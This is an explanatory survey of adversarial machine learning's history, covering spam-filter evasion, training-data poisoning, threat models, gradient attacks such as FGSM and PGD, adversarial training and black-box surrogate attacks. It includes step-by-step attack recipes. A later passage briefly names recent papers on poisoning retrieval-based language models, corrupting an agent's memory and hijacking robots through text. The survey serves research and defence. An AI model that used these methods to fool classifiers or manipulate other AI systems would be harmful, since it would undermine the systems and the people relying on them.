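# How research on attacks against machine learning developed, and what shaped its agenda

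## What adversarial machine learning studies and how fast it has grown

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defenses against them. A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The standard theory assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples and are independent of one another. The deep-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that an attacker can violate both assumptions by searching for unusual inputs and, after finding one that causes a mistake, sending it repeatedly. A filter that errs on one ordinary message in a thousand can therefore err on every message from a spammer who has found the right wording.

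The field started with spam filters and malware detectors in the 2000s, spread to image classifiers in the 2010s and now covers language models and the software agents that run on them. Much of its vocabulary dates from the early years.

### Kinds of attack

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker wants and when the attacker acts. An integrity attack causes a mistake that the system doesn't catch, but otherwise leaves the system working. An availability attack causes so many errors, or so much delay, that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. A confidentiality attack extracts information about the model or the data behind it. Any of these can happen during training, when the attacker tampers with the data, or at test time, when the attacker can only choose the inputs to a finished model. The table follows a grid from the keynote *Wild Patterns* (2025) by Battista Biggio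 of the University of Cagliari, who co-wrote several of the early papers. The examples are illustrations.

| Goal | During training | At test time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning or backdoor: an attacker slips doctored samples into a malware detector's training data so that it later lets one particular program through. | Evasion: a spammer misspells a few telltale words and the filter delivers the message. |
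| Availability | Indiscriminate poisoning: an attacker sends spam stuffed with everyday words, and a filter that trains on it starts blocking ordinary mail. | Sponge attack: a user sends a speech model a recording that makes it talk without stopping, which ties up the computer. |
| Confidentiality | Poisoning for leakage: an attacker adds training records that make the finished model easier to pump for private data. | Extraction, inversion and membership inference: an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to copy the model or to recover facts about its training data. |

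Biggio's keynote includes a worked example of evasion. A simple filter gives each word a weight and labels a message as spam if the weights sum to more than zero. One message contains "start" (+2), "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" (+1 each), for a total of +6. The spammer changes two of the words to "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognize, and the total falls to +3. Adding "campus", which has a weight of −4 because it appears mostly in legitimate mail, lowers the total to −1. The message now passes the filter, and a human reader can still understand it.

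The altered message is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, who coined the term, notes that its meaning has changed. It first meant an image with a change too small to see. Goodfellow now prefers to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and includes a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model could only tag as "material". Under this definition, the input does not have to cause a mistake. If only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare models.

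### Threat models and access

An attack means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) split the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or parameters, so they collect similar data, train a surrogate model and attack that instead. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs.

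Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge of the target. To fool a malware detector that watches programs as they run, an attacker must at least know that it works this way, because inserting code that never executes would change nothing. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, and asks authors to specify how much they allow. Goodfellow also wants them to state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins. Defense becomes extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first and the attacker can respond, and Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

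Then there is the question of how much the attacker may change. Malware has to keep working after the alteration, and spam has to keep selling. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure the change with a norm, a formula that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Four are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
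- L2 squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, like ordinary distance in space.
- L∞ takes the single largest change to any pixel.

The choice of distance measure affects which changes an attacker is allowed to make. Goodfellow compared distances on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it clearly readable but moves the image an L2 distance of 4.8. MNIST also contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in L2. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9, in which case the model's answer should change. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits in the comparison is 0.76 apart, so a budget of 0.3 allows the noise but not the redrawn digit.

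According to Goodfellow, the budget for changes to an image keeps the correct label known, so researchers can score a model on millions of altered images without paying anyone to look at them. Many people assume the budget exists to keep the changes invisible. The case for L∞ applies mainly to images, and Goodfellow suggests that work on malware should look at changes that preserve what a program does.

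### From spam filters to gradients, 2004 to 2013

Spammers were disguising their messages well before academics took an interest. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described how to do it systematically. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he mailed himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words, and trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through to learn which words worked.

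In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tried a simpler attack, padding a short spam message with words from a list of common English. When they added 100 of these words, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 copies as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. When they added 100 random dictionary words instead, it accepted none. A second filter, CRM114, caught every copy in both tests, so this early work already showed that an attack that succeeds against one system can fail against another.

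In the same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formally described spam filtering as a game with payoffs. In its simplest scenario, the spammer earns 20 points for a message that gets through and loses one point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice, which adds up evidence word by word much as in Biggio's example. On a collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94 before the attack and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that takes the spammer's best strategy into account and checks whether an innocent-looking message might be disguised spam, and this filter missed 93.

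That large recovery depends on each side knowing the other's costs and methods exactly. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and they became innocent again.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do just by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrive. Their algorithm starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and changes it step by step toward the desired spam. Each step removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and the algorithm keeps the result only if it still passes the filter. They proved that, when all word changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as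 many changes as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a 23,000-word dictionary, the attack needed to change a median of 23 words against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter, which also weights words. Finding those changes took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 queries. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000 but raised the number of changes to 34 and 12. These are a lot of test emails for one spam message, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected that an attacker could do much better.

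By 2006 there was enough of this work to classify. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed three axes. Attacks could be causative (altering the training data) or exploratory (probing a finished model); targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate; and aimed at integrity or availability. Their running example was a network intrusion detector. A causative availability attack might teach it to reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. The grid above derives from this scheme and adds a row for confidentiality.

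An attack of that kind soon appeared for email. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) quoted the abstract of *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, which describes making SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. The attacker sent spam containing huge dictionaries, so that the filter came to associate ordinary words with spam. Mason added that he had not seen spammers do this.

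Until then, most evasion attacks had worked on linear models, which add up weights, and many people hoped that more complicated models would be safe. Biggio's keynote quotes a 2013 paper by Šrndić and Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion they could devise fooled a nonlinear classifier on 0.025% of malicious files but succeeded half the time against a linear one. They had no rigorous explanation for the difference but attributed it to nonlinearity.

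Biggio and colleagues removed that hope with two papers that treated attacks as optimization problems. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) covered attacks on the training data of support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. The 2013 paper covered evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model. Let g(x) be the score the model gives input x for being malicious. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes g(x + δ) as low as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ within a budget ε. To find it, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, and takes a step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the total change exceeds the budget, the attacker brings it back within the limit, then repeats the process. This works on any model with a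 smooth score, including nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks.

In the PDF experiments, the attacker could only add keywords to a file. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack both with full knowledge of the target and with a surrogate model trained on 100 files, compared with the target's 500. By 2014, Šrndić and Laskov were themselves using the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Their earlier test had used too weak an attack, a mistake that researchers later repeated many times with other defenses.

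### Did the field begin in 2014?

Biggio and Roli argue that the field began before 2014. They cite the spam papers, the Barreno taxonomy, a 2007 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS, and an annual workshop on AI and security that held its tenth edition in 2017. Many papers date the field to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks could misread imperceptibly altered images. Biggio and Roli call that date the field's primary misconception. In their view, the deep-learning researchers were rediscovering well-known phenomena.

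Goodfellow, a co-author of the Szegedy paper, makes the narrower claim that Biggio and Szegedy worked on gradient-based attacks on neural networks concurrently. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, which appeared online late that year, but Goodfellow has a 2012 email from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio that mentions Szegedy's results.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The dates fit two independent discoveries of the technique, with Biggio's group publishing first, and Biggio's keynote also describes the 2014 result as an independent rediscovery. Biggio and Roli are right about the field as a whole. The change in 2014 was a larger audience, for which Goodfellow offers a plausible reason. Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that hardly anyone was interested in another kind. Once they had reached human-level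 scores on some benchmarks, a confident error on an image that looked unchanged attracted attention.

### Counting the papers

Biggio and Roli report that more than 150 papers on the subject were posted to arXiv, the main preprint repository for computer science, in the two years before their survey. The best-known running count after that is a list kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, links to it as an unfiltered list of "all 1000+ adversarial example papers". The list stopped updating in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a research group there announced a continuation. The continuation had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, 226 of them from August.

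Carlini's list grew by roughly 180 papers a month from late 2019 until it ended, and its continuation has grown by roughly 240 a month. These figures don't show whether the pace is still rising, and August's count was slightly below the continuation's monthly average.

The titles have also changed. Carlini's guide of 2018 and 2019 recommends *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The entries for August 2026 include *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, about robots that take instructions from text in their surroundings; *CamoDocs*, a poisoning attack on language models that search a document store; and *Salami Attack*, which corrupts the memory of the software agent OpenClaw. The same month also has new papers on older subjects, including transferable image attacks, malware detectors and camouflage clothing.

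The totals only approximate the field's growth. arXiv as a whole grew over these years, so some of the increase would have happened in almost any branch of machine learning. The totals also miss much of the early spam and malware work, which was published in conference proceedings, so 2014 looks more like a beginning than it was.

Joining the two lists creates a further problem. The Waseda group selects papers with a classifier that learned from the vocabulary of Carlini's entries, and includes anything that scores 40% or more. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. That is very good ranking, but the tests did not measure how many irrelevant papers score at least 40% when the classifier runs over everything on arXiv, where relevant papers are a small minority. Some probably do. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls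 with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* scored 73%, though its title suggests it is about using machine learning to catch attacks on websites, not about attacks on machine learning. *When Prompts Control Robots*, which is directly about attacks on AI systems, scored only 59%. A classifier trained on the field's older vocabulary is likely to be least reliable on its newest topics, so the Waseda list may well undercount the work on language models and agents.

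## The small-perturbation problem and the first attack algorithms

Many researchers who joined the field after 2014 worked on one narrow form of evasion. They took an image that a neural network classified correctly and looked for a very slight change to its pixels that would make the network misclassify it. Between 2013 and 2017, a handful of papers expressed this problem mathematically and provided the attacks and the training method that much of the later work on images builds on.

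### From observation to optimization problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They were testing the expectation that a network that recognizes a photo of a bus will still recognize it when every pixel is changed slightly.

Write an image as a list x of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label the network gives it. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for a change r that solves this problem:

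minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

That is, find the smallest change, measured in L2, that produces the label l and still leaves a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward for a computer, because a label either flips or doesn't, and a failed attempt gives no hint about which way to go next. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss for label l falls smoothly as the network gives l a higher probability. The problem becomes:

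minimize c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c controls how heavily the size of the change is penalized. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimization routine, and searched over values of c for a small change that still produced the wrong label. The method can't guarantee the smallest possible change, because a network's loss has many local minima and the routine may stop at one that isn't the lowest. The later Carlini-Wagner attack refined the same approach.

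The 2013 attack by Biggio's group set a limit on how much the input could change. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Later papers on images mostly used a fixed limit.

Szegedy and colleagues altered photos of several unrelated things so slightly that they looked the same as the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled all of them "ostrich". On MNIST, they found that small changes in certain directions did more harm than much larger random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes designed for a particular classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

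### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow because it had to solve a separate optimization problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. They derived this method by analyzing how a linear model responds to small changes in its input.

A linear model's score is w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker adds a change η to the inputs, the score becomes w·x + w·η. If no input may change by more than ε (an L∞ constraint), the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each input with a negative weight, which gives η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the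 same.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Changing one input by ε then moves the score by about 0.00031. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up to 3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about √3,072 × 0.00031, or 0.017. Suppose also that a score above zero means "cat" and this image scores −0.5. The aligned changes raise the score to +0.46, while the random ones barely move it, although both alter every input by the same amount.

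The aligned change has √n times the typical effect of the random one, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 times for a 224 × 224 color photo. Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why random noise does so little damage.

They suspected that neural networks would behave in much the same way, because designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If so, an attacker can treat the network as linear around the image and use its gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method:

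η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss for a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓ J with one run of backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each component and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

The report on CleverHans, an early attack library, gives the formula without the sign function (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). Without that function, each pixel would move in proportion to its own gradient, and ε would no longer be the size of the change.

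The method worked well given how little computation it needed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. In the field's best-known illustration, a change of 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, makes the classifier GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

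Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the paper's method finds every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. An image and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, so the network was less linear in the direction of the attack. This counts against the strict form of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear around each image. But a function with many pieces can still rise fairly steadily, and the attack only needs the gradient to point in roughly the right direction.

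### Taking many small steps

When the loss does curve, a single large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. With ε = 8 and α = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 might increase to 101, 102 and 103, then decrease if its gradient changes sign, but it always stays between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues used 10 steps for ε = 8, enough for a pixel to reach either limit.

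They compared the attacks on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. Even at the smallest perturbation budget (ε), the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy barely fell further until ε passed 32, and by then the noise was starting to make the images hard for people to recognize too. The iterated attack fooled the classifier more often when ε was below 48, and it made much finer changes to the images.

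Many of these mistakes were dull, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. To get more interesting ones, Kurakin and colleagues also ran the attack toward the label that the classifier considered least likely for each image, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane. This version differs only in using the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracting the step instead of adding it.

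Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, is nearly the same algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

L is again the loss, and Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection is clipping. PGD differs from the earlier attack in starting from a random point within the budget around the image. The attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the result with the highest loss.

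Restarts help because a search that follows gradients may end on a minor peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how serious this problem was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but nearly all had about the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that inputs with much higher loss might exist in isolated spots that gradients don't lead to.

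### Adversarial training

An obvious defense is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but making the examples with L-BFGS was too slow to do on a large scale. The one-step attack was fast enough. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its altered version, and they kept generating new altered versions as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples from the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

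These results came from testing the network with the same one-step attack it had trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way learn to recognize the narrow set of changes the one-step attack makes, and show no resistance to PGD. They also pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. That accuracy can't reflect real robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform gray.

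They proposed to start from the guarantee that a defender would want, and expressed it as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, here every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that makes a fixed network's loss as large as possible. The outer minimization is the defender's problem of choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

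Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, the computer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters using the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is, under certain conditions, the right one for the outer problem. Neural networks don't strictly meet these conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

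The table gives the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured for their trained networks. The attacker had full access to the networks, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

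The MNIST result was a large improvement, since an ordinarily trained network of the same design scored only 6.4% under the one-step attack. The result on CIFAR-10 was much weaker, and Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training. Each training batch needed several extra gradient computations for the attack. Robustness also required larger networks, and some small ones trained against PGD learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

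The table also shows why a reported robustness score is only an upper limit. The CIFAR-10 network scores ten points higher under the one-step attack than under 20 steps of PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the score further. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack both networks.

### Why it made a good research problem

The small-perturbation problem was easy to study. A basic attack needed only one run of backpropagation, and the fixed budget kept the changes small enough that researchers still knew the correct labels. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use gradients to decide how to change them. Gradients are harder to use on words and program instructions, which can't be changed by small amounts.

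A fixed norm and budget also let researchers compare results. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defense needs a precise threat model because otherwise no experiment can prove its claims wrong. A single better attack can refute the claim "robust to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10". Researchers settled on a few such budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took the budgets for their public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, from the existing literature: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A shared budget didn't make scores fully comparable, because a high score could still come from a badly programmed attack. Papernot and colleagues gave this as a reason for everyone to use the same attack code.

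The precise definition also makes proofs possible. A certified defense proves, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the label. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the general name for norms such as L2 and L∞) that nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge the similarity, but the attacker could try to fool that one too.

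Finally, the problem was easy to state but hard to solve. Calculating exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Defenses improved slowly but visibly. The top score on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 66.56%, with the help of extra training data, by the time Croce and colleagues revised their paper in 2021.

Slow progress and existing tools both became reasons to stay with the problem. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), which proposes a defense, leaves out attackers who ignore the budget because "even in such a simple setting, progress has been limited". *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified defenses, concentrates on norm-bounded attackers because methods for them are well developed and researchers can extend them to other cases. Both reasons are sensible for a single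 paper, but when many papers follow them, the field keeps working on the same problem whether or not it resembles what real attackers do.

### Do real attackers keep to a budget?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) thought that the small-perturbation problem mostly didn't match real attacks. They found well over fifty recent defense papers that used the same "standard rules", in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add any change whose norm is at most ε. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would be bound by such rules.

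The attackers Gilmer and colleagues found had much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture, a large border or footage filmed from a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A thief can hold anything up to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera. These attackers might prefer subtle changes, but none of them needs an input that looks identical to some original. The researchers could not find a compelling case of a real product where the attacker would need one.

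They also went through the examples that defense papers used. The most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to miss it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Another was a license plate altered to fool traffic cameras. A driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the photo, because it also works when a person checks the photo.

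Even if an attacker did need to be subtle, a norm would be a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but counts as a large change in all the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues showed that this matters for defenses by attacking the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget. They changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random straight line across the image also worked, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

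An attacker may succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones and waiting for the model to misclassify one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training can make it easier by raising the error rate on unaltered images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training.

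Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He argued that attackers care whether mistakes are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models, which ordinary test error doesn't measure. The right trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers are present. For one defense he had helped develop, the loss of ordinary accuracy was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation used a robustness score from a 10-step attack, so a stronger attack could raise the figure.

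The paper also explains how the standard rules came about. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions amounted to training directly on the evaluation measure, and they did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues still credited the rules with making follow-up research easy, and suggested that authors present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

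There are good reasons to study small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

They also answer the objection on security grounds. They agree that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that passing its tests doesn't make a model secure, but they think a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical.

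The reply is convincing when the real attacker can do everything the imaginary one can and more. Someone who uploads an image file to a content filter controls every pixel, so a filter that fails within the budget will fail against that person too. The reply is less convincing when the attacker can't control the pixels, as when someone puts a sticker on a road sign but can't change the rest of the picture that the camera takes. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the standard attacker is too weak in some respects and too strong in others.

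Even a necessary condition may be a poor research goal if progress toward it doesn't help with anything else, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only against L∞ changes, stayed fairly accurate against L2 changes of up to 4.5. But an L2 change that large can turn some digits into others, so the result suggests that the L2 attack was too weak. Other researchers soon fooled the network with small changes measured in other norms. Mangal and colleagues cite later studies in which training against small perturbations did improve robustness to other kinds of change. They also describe how researchers have reused the mathematics, for example by limiting the angle through which an attacker may rotate an image.

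Mangal and colleagues conclude that the problem is still worth studying but concede that its practical impact is unclear. Ten years after the first results, companies were deploying models that were still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and few had adopted certified defenses.

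## Transferability and attacks without access to the model

A gradient attack needs the model's parameters, which companies that sell predictions over the internet usually keep secret. That secrecy offers limited protection because an input that fools one model often fools another, which researchers call transferability. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2013 between networks with different designs, and between networks trained on separate parts of MNIST. An attack developed on a surrogate model can therefore work on the target too.

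Biggio's group had already used surrogate models against PDF detectors, but trained them on a separately collected set of files. In 2016, researchers showed that an attacker with almost no data could still fool models hosted by commercial services. Keeping a model secret no longer looked like much protection, and making attacks transfer better became a separate line of research.

### Building a copy of the target

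Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can send inputs to a model and see only the label that comes back. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a neural network, the surrogate, on these labeled images.
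4. Make one new image from each existing image and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then attack the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method and send the results to the target.

The fourth step uses this formula:

x_new = x + λ sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

Here c is the label that the target gave to image x, F_c(x) is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The new image is x moved in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, so the target's label for it helps locate the boundary between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried making new images by adding random noise, but the surrogates did not learn from them, probably because the noisy images were too unlike real inputs.

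Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after three rounds, at 800 images, and then add only 400 per round. Six rounds then take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

The table shows how often each service misclassified the altered digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The services had classified between 92% and 95% of unaltered digits correctly.

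| Service | Surrogate | Starting images | Queries | Misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMind | Neural network | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network | 100 drawn by the researchers | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 88.94% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, fewer additions per round | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 95.83% |
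| Google | Logistic regression, fewer additions per round | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The two surrogates used against MetaMind recognized only 81% and 67% of test digits, compared with about 95% for the target. In a test on traffic signs, attacks made with a surrogate that was 60% accurate transferred about as well as those made with surrogates that were 71% accurate. An attacker needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the target, which is easier to get than one that is equally accurate.

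The names of the companies make these results sound more alarming than they are. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to each service, had it train a digit classifier for their own account, and then attacked that classifier. They didn't know what kind of model the service had built, but they knew its training data, though the attack made little use of it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google product in this test was meant for customers' own data. That paper instead attacks Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own images.

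Surrogates also helped test defenses. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. A one-step attack using the network's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, while the same attack through a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the network's gradients must have been misleading. This flaw, in which a defense hides useful gradients without making the model more robust, is called gradient masking. When they trained the network with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time, although that result doesn't cover attacks with more than one step.

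Later in 2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning* extended the method to other kinds of models. Neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. A surrogate gives the attacker a gradient to follow, which a decision tree lacks even when the attacker has full access to it.

### Making attacks transfer better

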